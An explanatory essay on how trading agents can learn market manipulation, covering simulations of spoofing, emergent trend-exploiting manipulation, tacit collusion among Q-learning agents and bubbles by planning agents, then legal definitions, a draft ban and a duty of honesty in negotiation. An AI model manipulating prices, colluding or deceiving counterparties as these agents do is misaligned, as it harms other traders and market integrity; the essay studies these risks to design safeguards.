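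The researchers solved this model by value iteration, which computes the best action in every square from full knowledge of the rules, so the trader did not learn by trial and error. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares, usually tied with an honest trade. In the square beside the obstacle, spoofing alone was best because it led to the target in two moves, while the honest route took four.

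When the researchers raised the cost of every spoofing action to 4.53, as a fine would, only honest trades remained optimal. That figure is consistent with a target that gives a reward of 1 at every step once the trader has arrived, which with γ = 0.95 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. From the square beside the obstacle, the honest route is then worth 12.58, and the spoofing route is worth 17.10 minus the cost of the spoof, so the honest route is worth more once that cost passes 4.52. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, because spoofing was still optimal in some squares when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten.

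Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also simulated profits over 92-day periods of rising share indices. Buying and holding earned 5.83% on average, honest active trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. These figures are weak evidence about real spoofing. Recorded index prices cannot react to a simulated order, so the extra growth had to come from the model's own assumptions.

The grid has a similar weakness, because the researchers included spoofing among the options and made it work every time in the basic version. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a more complex grid. The model does show that equal costs are not enough to make honesty the best policy. The optimal trader also used pinging, for the same reason it used spoofing. In pinging, which was controversial but not illegal, a fast trader posts orders and cancels them almost instantly to detect hidden orders.

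### Manipulation that nobody designed

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) asked whether a trading agent would manipulate the market even if its builder did not intend it to, partly because the builder might then escape liability under American law. He gave the agent no manipulative options. It could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, 800 times in a run at regular intervals.

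The agent traded with 900 simulated investors. Each investor predicted the price from the share's true value (fixed at 10,000), the recent trend, and chance. The agent's trades moved the price, and the investors reacted to the change.

Mizuta trained the agent with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm began with 10,000 random schedules of 800 actions each and ran every schedule in the market. It kept the 400 that earned the most, replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400, and changed some actions at random. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million market runs in total.

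Under the best schedule, the agent bought heavily at the beginning, which pushed the price up. Trend-following investors then kept the price rising above the true value, even though the agent had nearly stopped buying. The agent later sold its shares for more than it had paid.

The agent's purchases were real, and it never posted a false order or made a false statement. Mizuta still calls this manipulation, and the test of what the agent would have earned if nobody had misread its orders supports his view. If investors had known that the price was rising only because the agent was buying, they would have had no reason to follow it. The agent would have pushed up the price it was paying and then found nobody to sell to at a profit.

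The experiment has two serious limits. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and every schedule faced the same investors making the same random choices, so the winning schedule is mostly fitted to those choices and would probably not work under others. The investors were also easily led, because they could give the trend a weight as high as 100 but the true value a weight of at most 1.

Mizuta replies that one case is enough to show that this can happen. He is right, and the point matters to anyone who relies on a lawful goal to keep an agent honest, but one case cannot show how often agents would manipulate. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of compliance controls for trading agents, cites another case, from work by Byrd, in which a reinforcement-learning trader discovered spoofing.

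### Why the agent's orders must move prices in training

Mizuta repeated the search with the agent trading at the prices the market would have produced without it, so its orders had no effect. Firms usually evaluate trading programs this way through backtesting, which replays recorded prices and calculates what the program would have earned. This time the search found no manipulative strategy. The agent mostly bought shares because they were cheaper than their true value.

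An agent can discover that moving prices is profitable only if its own orders move prices while it learns. In a backtest of the Q-learning example, the offer stays at 10.00 however many shares the agent pretends to sell. Posting false orders only delays the purchase, so the Q-value of posting them stays at 18, and the agent keeps buying honestly, which is worth 20.

This offers some reassurance about agents trained only on recorded prices, but firms have good reasons to train them differently. An agent can't learn from a backtest how much its own large orders will cost, so a firm that places such orders will want a simulator that responds to them, or will let the agent keep learning in the live market. In either setting, the agent could learn to manipulate the market.

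An agent could also learn to manipulate prices without meeting this condition. Historical records include orders from people who manipulated prices, and an agent trained to imitate profitable traders could copy those orders without ever having moved a price itself. A language-model agent doesn't need to discover spoofing, because its training text describes it.

The "manipulator" agent in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) could not manipulate anything. Aldridge and colleagues trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Each agent could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested. Its basic reward was its return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for being invested during a crash. The "rational" agent received extra penalties for risk and frequent trading, and the "retail" agent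 received a bonus for following recent price trends. The "manipulator" received a bonus every time it changed its position.

That bonus was meant to represent practices such as wash trading, which produce a lot of activity. If the bonus is κ for each unit of change, the cost of trading is c, and recent volatility is σ, then the bonus covers the cost of a trade whenever κ is greater than about c/σ, whatever the price does next. Higher volatility lowers this threshold, which may be why short-term volatility was one of the strongest influences on the manipulator's choices.

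The manipulator had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but they lasted the longest. These findings come from one training run per configuration, and the researchers judged them partly by eye. More importantly, all three agents traded at recorded prices that they could not affect, so manipulation was impossible. Aldridge and colleagues rewarded one symptom of manipulation, and their results measure the losses of a program that trades too much, not the effect of manipulation on a market. Mizuta, by contrast, rewarded only profit, and manipulation resulted.

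### Collusion without an agreement

Agents that trade alongside each other can also learn to stop competing. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where speculators have private information about an asset's value. Noise traders buy and sell at random, long-term investors trade without regard to the speculators' information, and a market maker sets the price. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the market as an indefinitely repeated, generalised version of Kyle's 1985 model, a standard account of trading on private information.

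Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents. In their slides, each agent i chooses its order x to solve

V(s) = max { E[u | s, x] + ρ × E[V(s′)] }

where E stands for an expected value, u is the agent's own payoff, and ρ discounts the value of the states that follow. The formula contains no term for the other agents' profits. Any cooperation must therefore arise because it pays each agent separately.

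A simplified example shows why it can be profitable. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 1.20 more than its current price, and that every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by 0.01. Both pay the resulting price.

| Orders | Rise in price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | 0.80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | 0.60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
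| First buys 4,500, second buys 3,000 | 0.75 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

If each speculator considers only its immediate profit, each buys 4,000 shares. As a cartel, they would each buy 3,000 and earn more. But if the second speculator buys only 3,000, the first can make an extra 225 by buying 4,500 instead of 3,000.

Dou and colleagues found that the agents earned collusive profits when there was little noise in the market and when there was a lot, but not in between. At low noise, the agents used what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each agent trades cautiously as long as the price stays within a certain range, and aggressively for a while if the price leaves it. In the example, a rise of 0.75 instead of 0.60 shows that somebody bought too much. If both speculators then buy 4,000 shares in each of the next two rounds, the one that bought too much gains 225 from its large order but loses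 200 in each of those two rounds. The agents don't have to agree on this strategy, because each one only has to learn that large orders lead to lower profits in later rounds.

This threat works only if the agents can infer each other's orders from the price. When noise traders regularly move the price by 1.00 in either direction, they can't detect an extra 0.15. The collusive profits at high noise come instead from what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, in which the agents give up aggressive trading too readily after bad results.

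Suppose an agent's Q-values are 2,025 for the large order and 1,800 for the small one, leaving later rounds aside. It places the large order, noise traders happen to push the price up by another 1.00, and it loses 2,475. With α = 0.1, the Q-value of the large order falls to 0.9 × 2,025 − 0.1 × 2,475 = 1,575, so the agent switches to the small one. If it has almost stopped exploring by then, it will rarely try the large order again and may never discover that the loss was bad luck. The same price swing would cost the agent a third less on a small order.

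Goldstein calls the low-noise behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise behaviour "artificial stupidity". Both harm the market, because they reduce liquidity and make prices less informative. When the speculators in the example hold back, the price moves only half way to the asset's true value instead of two thirds. The extra 400 they earn between them comes from whoever sold to them too cheaply.

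Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, while the Wharton paper denies any agreement, communication or intent. The word does describe the high-noise case poorly, since no agent there responds to what another does. It fits the low-noise case better, because each agent holds back to avoid retaliation, and real cartels discipline their members in much the same way.

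Neither case gives anyone a false picture of supply, demand or value. A speculator that buys 3,000 shares when it could have bought 4,000 misleads nobody. A ban on manipulation would therefore not cover this behaviour, and a principal who wants an agent to compete needs a separate rule. Compliance staff would also struggle to detect it by looking for suspicious messages. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that the collusion happens without any communication or intention to coordinate.

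### Agents that can plan

The agents in the collusion experiments react to past outcomes. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes planning as pursuing long-term goals by anticipating the effects of current actions. Goldstein calls the method coupled Q-learning. It adds structure to the algorithm to better predict how events will unfold.

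With this ability, the agents moved from holding back to manipulating the price. When the asset's true value rises, they buy aggressively at the same time and push the price above that value. Other investors buy because the price is rising, which pushes it higher still. The agents then sell, and the price falls back to the true value. Goldstein's 2026 slides describe the result as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal.

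Suppose the true value rises from 10.00 to 10.50, and the agents buy at an average of 10.30. If they waited for the price to settle at 10.50, they would earn 0.20 a share. If trend followers push the price up to 11.00 and the agents sell on the way down at an average of 10.80, they earn 0.50 a share. Most of the extra 0.30 comes from the trend followers who bought near the top.

Mizuta's agent exploited the same weakness, but it acted alone. Here several agents have to buy and sell together, and each could have an incentive to sell before the others. As in the first paper, the agents do not communicate. Goldstein says the mechanism that keeps them coordinated resembles that paper's price triggers but is more complex. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) identifies the potential victims as positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices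 rise and sell after they fall.

The simpler Q-learning agents did not produce this pattern of prices. They had the same goal, profit, so the difference in behaviour came from the agents' capabilities. If a firm finds in testing that an agent trades honestly and then gives it a better planning method, the firm can't assume that the test result still holds.

### Do simulated results carry over to real markets?

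People may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, so the results of experiments on them may not hold elsewhere. Goldstein argues that experiments on trading algorithms largely avoid this problem because algorithms do not distinguish between the two settings. He therefore considers the results "quite credible" as evidence about real markets.

This is reasonable for Q-learning agents, which can't try to please the experimenter or take more risks because the money is imaginary. It is less clear for language-model agents. The prompt in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes an asset with five equally likely values, and a model trained on economics papers could well recognise this as an experiment.

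But external validity also depends on whether the simulated market resembles a real one. This probably matters more for learning agents than for people, because human traders bring habits and knowledge into the laboratory, whereas a Q-learning agent learns almost everything from the market it trains in. Goldstein found that the same agents collude at one level of noise and compete at another, so predicting their behavior on a real exchange requires knowing how noisy that exchange is.

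The simulated markets also leave out a great deal. The speculators in the collusion paper send only market orders, which they cannot cancel, so spoofing could not have emerged there even if it would be profitable elsewhere. Mizuta's investors keep following trends however much they lose. Real traders may adapt, though Wang and Wellman's experiments suggest that adaptation would reduce manipulation without ending it. But real agents can also do things these simulated ones cannot, such as trade in several markets at once or send messages, so the simulations may miss some kinds of misconduct.

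Training time is another difference. Mizuta's algorithm needed 15 million runs of the same day, which no real market can provide, and Yang notes that the collusion paper examines the agents after their learning has stabilised. An agent is therefore more likely to learn these strategies in a simulator and then use them in the market than to learn them there from scratch. Whether they succeed in the market depends on how accurately the simulator captures other traders' reactions.

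Mizuta checked that his simulated prices had two well-known features of real ones, frequent extreme changes and a tendency for volatile periods to cluster. His agent exploited the market's reaction to a large buyer, which could still be unrealistic in a simulation with both features. *TradeGauntlet* bases its price response on Nasdaq data. Its order book doesn't reproduce the usual statistical features of markets, so *TradeGauntlet* also replays real price paths.

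The best check would be to compare the simulations with the trades of learning agents on real exchanges. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers cannot currently do this because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

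## Stating a ban on manipulation

A principal who wants an agent to make money without manipulating the market has to tell the agent what manipulation is. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) think manipulation may be the most controversial concept in securities law. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, they quote Daniel Fischel and David Ross, who argued in 1991 that nobody had found a satisfactory definition and that the law should abandon the concept.

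Those who want to keep a ban on manipulation have defined manipulation by the trader's intent, the orders' effect on the market, the pattern of the orders, or the source of the profit. For a definition to bind a trading agent, the agent must be able to apply it before placing an order, and an examiner must be able to check afterwards whether the agent complied.

### What the trader intended

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing on futures and swaps markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, explained how it interprets this definition in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013).

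Congress banned two other practices in the same passage, neither of which requires intent. Buying at more than the lowest price on offer is an offence whatever the reason, although the CFTC does not plan to pursue a single accident. Disrupting the closing period, when trading determines the official settlement price, is an offence if the trader was at least reckless. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing, which requires that the trader meant to cancel the order.

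The CFTC gives four examples of spoofing. A trader might submit or cancel orders to:

- overload an exchange's quotation system;
- delay somebody else's trades;
- create a false appearance of depth in the market;
- move the price artificially up or down.

The layering agent's sell orders for 20,000 shares fit the examples about depth and price. Overloading a system or delaying a rival is closer to quote stuffing, which can work without misleading anyone about supply or demand.

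Industry groups asked the CFTC to limit the ban to traders who meant to mislead others and profit from it, and to exempt partly filled orders and any order that somebody could have accepted, however briefly. The CFTC adopted none of these proposals. It reads the ban as requiring only an intention to cancel, not an intention to mislead, and a single instance can break the law. A spoofed order can therefore be illegal even though, as Khorasanee points out, it is a real offer.

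The CFTC exempts cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to trade. For example, a firm may order more than it needs to be sure of covering a risk, then cancel the rest once it has enough. The exemption presumably also protects a market maker that posts copies of an order on several exchanges, because the market maker wants one of them to trade.

A ban on placing orders with the intent to cancel them does not cover agents that manipulate the market without cancelling orders, such as Mizuta's agent or one that buys shares to raise a reference price. Other laws may prohibit both, but if a principal copied only the spoofing definition into an agent's rules, those rules would still allow both kinds of manipulation.

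The definition is even harder to apply to a machine. The CFTC distinguishes spoofing from honest trading by looking at market conditions and the trader's pattern of orders and fills. With a person or a scripted program, an examiner can also read messages and design notes. But a Q-learning agent has only its table of values, which contains no readable plan.

Predicted cancellation is a poor substitute for intent. An honest agent that posts an order slightly behind the best price can work out from past data that it will cancel about 79 times out of 80, yet it would be glad to trade. A better test is whether the agent wants the order filled, but an agent could pass that test by showing that it would have gained from a fill it never sought. The layering agent, for example, offered shares at 10.02 when the market price was 10.00, and a sale at 10.02 could well be profitable.

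### What the orders did to the market

European law puts more weight on effects. Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, forbids anyone to engage in market manipulation or attempt it. Article 12 defines manipulation, and in the text that the European Union (2024) consolidated in December 2024, the trader's state of mind appears in only part of the definition:

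| Conduct that Article 12(1) covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Orders, trades or other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level | None stated |
| Orders, trades or other behaviour that affect a price and use a fictitious device or some other deception | None stated |
| Spreading information that has either of the effects in the first row | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
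| Supplying false or misleading inputs to a benchmark | Knew, or ought to have known, that they were false or misleading |
| Any other behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark | None stated |

The Regulation changed again on 5 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Market abuse amendments to EU MAR*, the changes concern when companies must disclose inside information, so the definition of manipulation should be unchanged.

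Intent still matters under the European rules, since it is hard to see how anyone could attempt manipulation, or use a deception, without meaning to. But a completed act that sends a misleading signal is covered without proof of intent, so the rules treat an agent that learned layering by trial and error the same way as a person who planned it. Article 12 also names algorithmic trading, and its examples include creating a misleading signal by entering orders that start or worsen a trend, which comes close to describing Mizuta's agent.

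The definition is broad. A market maker who posts the same 1,000 shares on three exchanges makes supply look larger than it is, which is a misleading signal if the definition is read literally. A trader accused under the first row has a defence only if they can show both a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has approved for that market. Regulators must consider, among other things, how open the practice is and whether it helps liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price), and they review each approval at least every two years. Because a legitimate reason alone is not enough, a firm that applied the text strictly to its agent might stop it from doing ordinary business.

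It is also unclear what an "artificial" price departs from, since nobody can observe the natural price. Fox and colleagues make a similar complaint about textbook definitions based on interference with supply and demand. Such definitions class the conduct as wrong but provide no way to recognise it.

In 2008 the economists Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan proposed a more exact test based on effects. As Fox and colleagues report it, a strategy counts as manipulation only if it both makes prices less accurate and makes the market less liquid. Requiring both effects protects ordinary traders, who often cause only one. Someone who buys on good research makes the price more accurate, though market makers may widen their spreads for fear of trading against better-informed buyers. Someone who sells shares to pay for a house may push the price away from the true value, but market makers welcome uninformed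 customers and can quote them narrower spreads.

Spoofing seems to do both kinds of harm, judging by Wang and Wellman's simulations and Williams and Skrzypacz's model.

Fox and colleagues object that a strategy that slightly improves accuracy but badly damages liquidity would pass Kyle and Viswanathan's test. They also argue that when a distorted price recovers quickly, the harm to accuracy is usually trivial and the main harm is to liquidity. In the layering example the price recovers within seconds, so whether the agent fails the test depends on whether a few seconds at 9.97 count as a loss of accuracy.

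The test also covers some conduct that deceives nobody, such as the tacit collusion that harmed both accuracy and liquidity in Dou and colleagues' experiments. Someone might want to ban that too, but calling it manipulation in the same sense as layering would be confusing.

An agent can't apply a test like Kyle and Viswanathan's to each order, because it doesn't know the asset's true value and one order's effect on the market's overall liquidity is too small to measure. Their conditions are more useful to someone deciding which strategies to forbid, who can run each strategy in a simulated market where the true value is known.

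### What the sequence of orders looked like

A program can check patterns much more easily than purpose. Lee, Eom and Park, whose study of the Korean exchange Hersch cites, defined a spoofing order without referring to purpose. Under their definition, the order must be at least twice the previous day's average order size and at least six ticks from the market price, and the trader must then place an order on the other side of the book before withdrawing the original one.

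This definition would not cover the layering agent. With a tick of 0.01, its sell orders at 10.02 and 10.03 are only two and three ticks above the best offer. Lowering the threshold to two ticks would include it, along with many more honest orders. The definition would also cover a trader who posts a large, distant sell order in good faith, then reads some good news, buys instead and cancels. Any fixed threshold has this problem. A learning agent makes it worse, because an agent that loses reward for crossing the threshold can learn to stop just short of it.

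The European Union uses patterns as warning signs. An annex to the Market Abuse Regulation lists indicators that regulators and firms must take into account, but that do not necessarily amount to manipulation. They include:

- trades that leave the same person owning the asset, as in a wash trade;
- trading concentrated in a short period, after which the price change reverses;
- orders that change the best prices, or the look of the book, and disappear before anyone trades against them;
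- orders or trades around the time when a reference price is calculated.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists specific patterns of manipulation, including trading that keeps a share's price above or below the level at which a related derivative pays out. It also lists pinging, which gathers information and gives hardly any false picture of supply or demand, so the list is wider than the working definition of manipulation used so far.

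The European Commission revised these patterns in its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026), says the changes respond to technical developments such as algorithmic trading and apply from 5 August 2026. Regulators may now measure an indicator over a period shorter or longer than a day. This matters for the layering agent, whose 20,000 shares could be a tiny part of a day's trading but most of the visible supply for a few seconds. A trader's pending orders can now count towards its position, and a price change that reverses only partly can count as a reversal.

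The revised description of layering still depends on intent. It refers to large orders on one side of the book, a trade on the other side, and the removal of "the orders with no intention to be executed". An examiner can use this pattern to find suspicious orders, but still has to decide which of them were not meant to be executed.

In order records, repeated cancellation on one side of the book straight after a trade on the other is a better sign of layering than a high rate of cancellation. A market maker that has placed copies of a sell order on several exchanges cancels the rest after it has sold, whereas a layering agent cancels its sell orders after it has bought. An honest trader who has just bought has less reason to withdraw an offer to sell, and more often keeps it or changes its price, though a change of mind can produce the same pattern.

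### Where the profit came from

Fox and colleagues start from the purpose of a trade and proceed by elimination. They list the acceptable reasons for trading, such as having information about the asset, providing liquidity, investing savings, raising cash or reducing a risk. If none of these explains some part of a person's trading, and that part still has an expected profit, the profit must come from the price movement that the trades themselves cause. They consider such trading harmful and without any benefit to offset the harm.

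Fischel and Ross doubted that anyone could profit in this way from trades alone, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down again. Suppose every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by 0.01 and every 1,000 sold lower it by 0.01. An agent that buys 10,000 shares drives the price from 10.00 to 10.10 and pays 10.05 on average. When it sells them, the price falls back to 10.00 and the agent receives 10.05 on average, so it gains nothing and still pays the costs of trading.

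The agent profits when its sales lower the price by less than its purchases raised it. If the sales lower the price by only half as much, the agent sells at an average of 10.075 and earns 250. Fox and colleagues call this naked open market manipulation. They accept that the necessary conditions are fairly rare, and would punish a trader only if there is proof that the trader had good reason to expect those conditions.

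Their clearest example is a bond that its holder can exchange for 250,000 worth of shares, valued at the share price on the day of exchange. If the share price is 10, the holder can exchange the bond immediately for 25,000 shares. Instead, the holder sells 50,000 borrowed shares, which drives the price from 10 to 5 and raises 375,000, at an average of 7.50 per share. The bond now converts into 50,000 shares, enough to return what the holder borrowed. The holder ends up with 375,000 instead of 250,000. The company supplies the shares, so the holder doesn't push the price back up by buying them. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 467 such bonds in which the issuers' shares fell by an average of 34% in the following year, though they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

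In open market manipulation with an external interest, the trader gains from the price through something other than the trades, such as a bonus tied to the share price on a certain day. The trader can lose money on the trades and still profit if the outside gain is larger, so Fischel and Ross's argument does not apply. Fox and colleagues cite evidence that share funds beat the American market index by 0.5 to 2 percentage points on the last day of a quarter, when investors compare results, and fell behind it the next day.

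The last of Fox and colleagues' three types is misstatement manipulation, in which someone spreads a falsehood about a company, trades at the distorted price and waits for the truth to come out. Layering does not fit neatly into any of the three, because the agent neither completes a sale nor makes a statement. But Fox and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and their account of improper purpose covers layering well enough.

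In 2012 the economists Shaun Ledgerwood and Paul Carpenter proposed organising the evidence into three parts: a trigger, the act that moves the price; a target, the position that gains; and a link between them. For the bond, the trigger is the sale of borrowed shares, the target is the right to convert, and the link is the share price on the day of conversion. In layering, the trigger is the false sell orders, the target is the purchase, and the link is the reaction of other sellers. An examiner can look for all three in trading records without first settling what anyone intended. But many honest firms hold one position that gains when they trade in another, so finding all three is a reason to investigate further.

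### Three agents under the profit-source test

The accounting idea can become a test for a single order. Let G be what the agent expects to gain from placing the order, after costs, and let G₀ be what it would gain if the order had no effect on prices. The order fails the test if

G > 0 and G₀ ≤ 0

which means that it was worth placing only because it would move a price.

The layering agent's sell orders reduce the cost of 1,000 shares from 10,000 to 9,970, so G is 30. If other sellers had not reacted, the orders would have gained nothing, so G₀ is 0 and they fail the test. The purchase passes, because the agent could resell the shares for 10.02 each and would gain 20 even at the ordinary price. Each order needs its own test, because the sell orders and the purchase together would be profitable even if other sellers had not reacted, and a combined test would miss the manipulation.

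Now suppose an agent holds a contract on 10,000 units that pays according to a reference price. Just before the market sets that price, the agent buys 5,000 shares and raises the price by 0.02. It then sells the shares for an average of 0.01 less than it paid, losing 50. The contract gains 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, so G is 150. If the purchases had not moved the price, the contract would have gained nothing from them, and buying and reselling the shares would at best have broken even. The purchases therefore fail the test. With the same loss of 50, the scheme is profitable whenever the contract covers more than 2,500 units, so an examiner can look for positions above that size.

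An honest fund wants 100,000 shares that it believes are worth 10.20 each. Its buying pushes the price from 10.00 to 10.10, and it pays 10.05 on average, so it expects to gain 0.15 a share, or 15,000 in total. If its buying had not moved the price, it would have paid 10.00 a share and would have expected to gain 20,000. The price impact costs the fund 5,000, so the purchase passes, even though it moved the price five times as far as the agent with the contract did.

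| Order or trade | G, with its effect on prices | G₀, without that effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering agent's sell orders | 30 | 0 | Fails |
| Purchases before the reference price | 150 | 0 at best | Fails |
| Fund's purchase of a large block | 15,000 | 20,000 | Passes |

The reference-price case also shows a weakness in asking what orders would have earned if nobody had misread them. Because the contract pays by formula, its counterparty loses 200 as long as the price still moves, even after working out exactly what the agent is doing. Asking about the price movement instead covers both this agent and the layering agent.

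The test suits agents that learn. Fox and colleagues would not call someone a manipulator for making money once from a price reaction she knew nothing about. A learning agent may know just as little, but its profit is not accidental if it posts false orders 200 times a day because its training rewarded the price fall that followed. Mizuta nearly applied this test when he compared a market that the agent's trades could move with one that they could not.

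### Where the test fails

Mixed motives are the hardest problem. Suppose the fund also holds a contract over 40,000 units tied to the closing price. If it buys its block just before the close, the rise of 0.10 earns it another 4,000. The purchase still passes the test, because the fund would have wanted the shares even if buying them had no effect on the price. The choice to buy at the close may be improper, but the test can detect that only by comparing this plan with buying at another time.

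Fox and colleagues would penalise anyone with an external interest who buys just before the moment that determines its value, because an innocent purchase at that time would be a great coincidence. This reasoning seems too confident. A dealer who has sold an option on a share may need to buy the share shortly before the option expires to cover the risk. The timing is a good reason to demand an explanation, but the dealer should be allowed to give one.

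The calculation also requires knowing every gain, but the agent's accounts do not show a manager's bonus or a borrower's benefit from keeping a share price above the level at which a lender could demand repayment. The European Commission's 2026 revision lets regulators consider this kind of exposure, including through debt covenants and calls for more collateral, even when the trader's position is small.

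Some misconduct makes money without moving a price. Quote stuffing does so by delaying other traders, and pinging does so by revealing information about their orders. Agents that tacitly collude profit by moving the price less than they would if they competed. All of these pass the test, so a principal who wants to forbid them needs other rules.

G₀ is also an estimate, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the order. Cont and colleagues' measure of order flow left about a third of price movement unexplained over ten-second intervals, so a single dip of 0.03 proves little. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise. If unrelated trading typically moves the price by 0.05 in either direction around each attempt, the average over 200 independent attempts has a typical error of 0.05 / √200, or about 0.004, and an average dip of 0.03 would stand out. An examiner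 can therefore be fairly sure about a habit but seldom about one order. The agent is better placed to judge a single order before sending it, at least if it already estimates its own price impact to keep its costs down.

### A draft requirement

No one of these definitions is enough, but they fail in different places. A workable ban could combine them like this:

1. The agent places an order only if it wants the trade at that price, and it records its reason first. It may post copies of one order on several exchanges if it can honour all of them.
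2. The agent does not place an order or make a trade that would not be worthwhile unless it moved a price. The calculation includes gains on other positions, and gains to the principal or to anyone connected with the principal.
3. If any of these parties gains from a change in a reference price, the agent does not trade in the asset during the period that determines that price, unless it has recorded a separate purpose that requires this timing.
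4. The agent does not send or cancel orders in a way that is likely to slow an exchange or delay other traders.
5. If the agent repeatedly cancels orders on one side of the book soon after trading on the other, it stops trading in that asset until a person has reviewed the records.
6. These rules apply whether or not anyone meant to mislead. The only exceptions are practices that the market's regulator has approved in advance and the principal has authorised.

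The opening clause keeps what is useful in the American definition of spoofing. It replaces the intention to cancel, which a learning agent may not have, with a requirement that orders be placed for the purpose of trading. An examiner can compare the record with what the agent did next. The allowance for copies protects ordinary market making.

The profit-source test in clause 2 is the most important part of the ban. It covers the layering agent that claims it would have sold at 10.02, and Mizuta's agent, which never cancelled anything. It also covers the bond holder and the agent with the contract, because it counts outside gains.

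Clause 3 deals with mixed motives, where the profit-source test is weakest, and uses Fox and colleagues' presumption about timing. The exception is for a dealer covering an option. It requires a record made beforehand because almost anyone can think of a good reason afterwards.

Clause 4 forbids an effect, to cover cases like quote stuffing, where the profit does not come from a price. An agent can comply by staying within message limits. The pattern in clause 5 is only a warning sign, because honest traders will sometimes match it and clever manipulators can avoid it.

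The final clause removes the excuse that nobody intended the result. It also uses the European idea of an accepted practice, but more narrowly. Under Article 12, an honest trader may need a regulator's approval merely because its orders gave a misleading signal. Here, approval matters only for conduct that the other clauses forbid, such as an arrangement to support trading in a small company's shares.

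The draft doesn't cover false statements or collusion, which need their own rules. Its weakest point is that the agent estimates its own price impact. If the agent underestimates how far its orders move the market, it may judge a manipulative order to be honest. An examiner should therefore repeat the calculation with a separate estimate, and over many orders at once.

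## Stating a duty of honesty

A language-model agent writes to counterparties, reports to its principal and may post in public, so it needs a rule about what it says as well as a ban on manipulative orders. The ban alone doesn't stop it from telling a supplier about a rival quote that never existed.

A duty of honesty has to treat four acts separately. An agent asserts a falsehood when it presents as fact something that its information contradicts or doesn't support. It implies a falsehood when it says something true that it can expect the listener to misunderstand in the agent's favour. It withholds information when it doesn't mention something nobody asked about. It refuses to answer when it openly declines a question.

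Honesty forbids false assertions and false implications, because both leave the listener with a false belief. It permits an agent to refuse openly to answer, or to stay silent unless the listener has good reason to infer something from the silence. The agent may still owe people facts they never asked for, but that is a duty of transparency.

### Three questions about a used lens

A photographer's agent is asking 560 for a used camera lens, but the photographer would take 450. Three people have enquired, but nobody has made an offer. The lens has a scratch on the barrel, and its autofocus sometimes fails. A buyer's agent asks for the lowest price, whether there are other bids, and whether the lens has any defects.

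| Question | False assertion | False implication | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | "I can't go below 500." | "The owner paid 900, so 500 would already hurt." | "I don't discuss my minimum." |
| Other bids | "Someone has offered 500." | "Several people have asked about it." | "I don't discuss other buyers." |
| Defects | "It works perfectly." | "There's a small scratch on the barrel." | "I don't answer questions about condition. You can inspect it." |

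Carson would let a hardened negotiator falsely claim that 500 is the lowest price they would accept, but an agent seldom knows whether the other side expects a bluff. The other side may be a novice, or a program that takes the figure literally. The agent also gives up little by being truthful, because it can decline to state its minimum and offer the lens at 500. It can even say "I won't sell it to you for less than 500", as long as it then lets a buyer who offers 490 walk away.

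The claim that several people have asked about the lens is true but suggests competition that doesn't exist. One way to catch such statements is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to make them if the buyer knew all the facts. A buyer who knew that nobody had made an offer would not care about the enquiries. The layering agent's false orders fail the same test.

An agent's refusal to answer a question can reveal the answer. Suppose a buyer would pay 500 if the seller had another offer and 460 if not, and half of all sellers have one. If the seller's agent reports real offers and otherwise refuses to answer, buyers infer from a refusal that there is no other offer. The agent then sells for 500 half the time and 460 the other half, an average of 480. If the agent always refuses, buyers can't tell whether there is another offer, and it sells for about 480 each time. Refusing therefore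 protects the owner only if the agent also refuses when the true answer would raise the price, but on average this costs the owner nothing. An agent that always claims to have another offer gets 500 from buyers who believe it and about 480 from buyers who have learned to ignore the claim.

If the buyer had not asked about defects, keeping quiet about the autofocus would be withholding, not deception. Once the buyer asks, an answer that mentions only the scratch is deceptive because it implies that nothing else is wrong. The agent has to mention the autofocus or openly decline to answer, and a sensible buyer will treat a refusal to discuss defects as a warning. The agent can still keep quiet about the owner's need for cash by Friday, since nobody asked about it and it has nothing to do with the lens.

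The owner could try to get around this by never telling the agent about the autofocus. The agent could then sincerely say that it knew of no defects. A duty that covered only the agent's knowledge would allow this, so the duty should also cover what the principal knows.

### Honest sellers and invented lives

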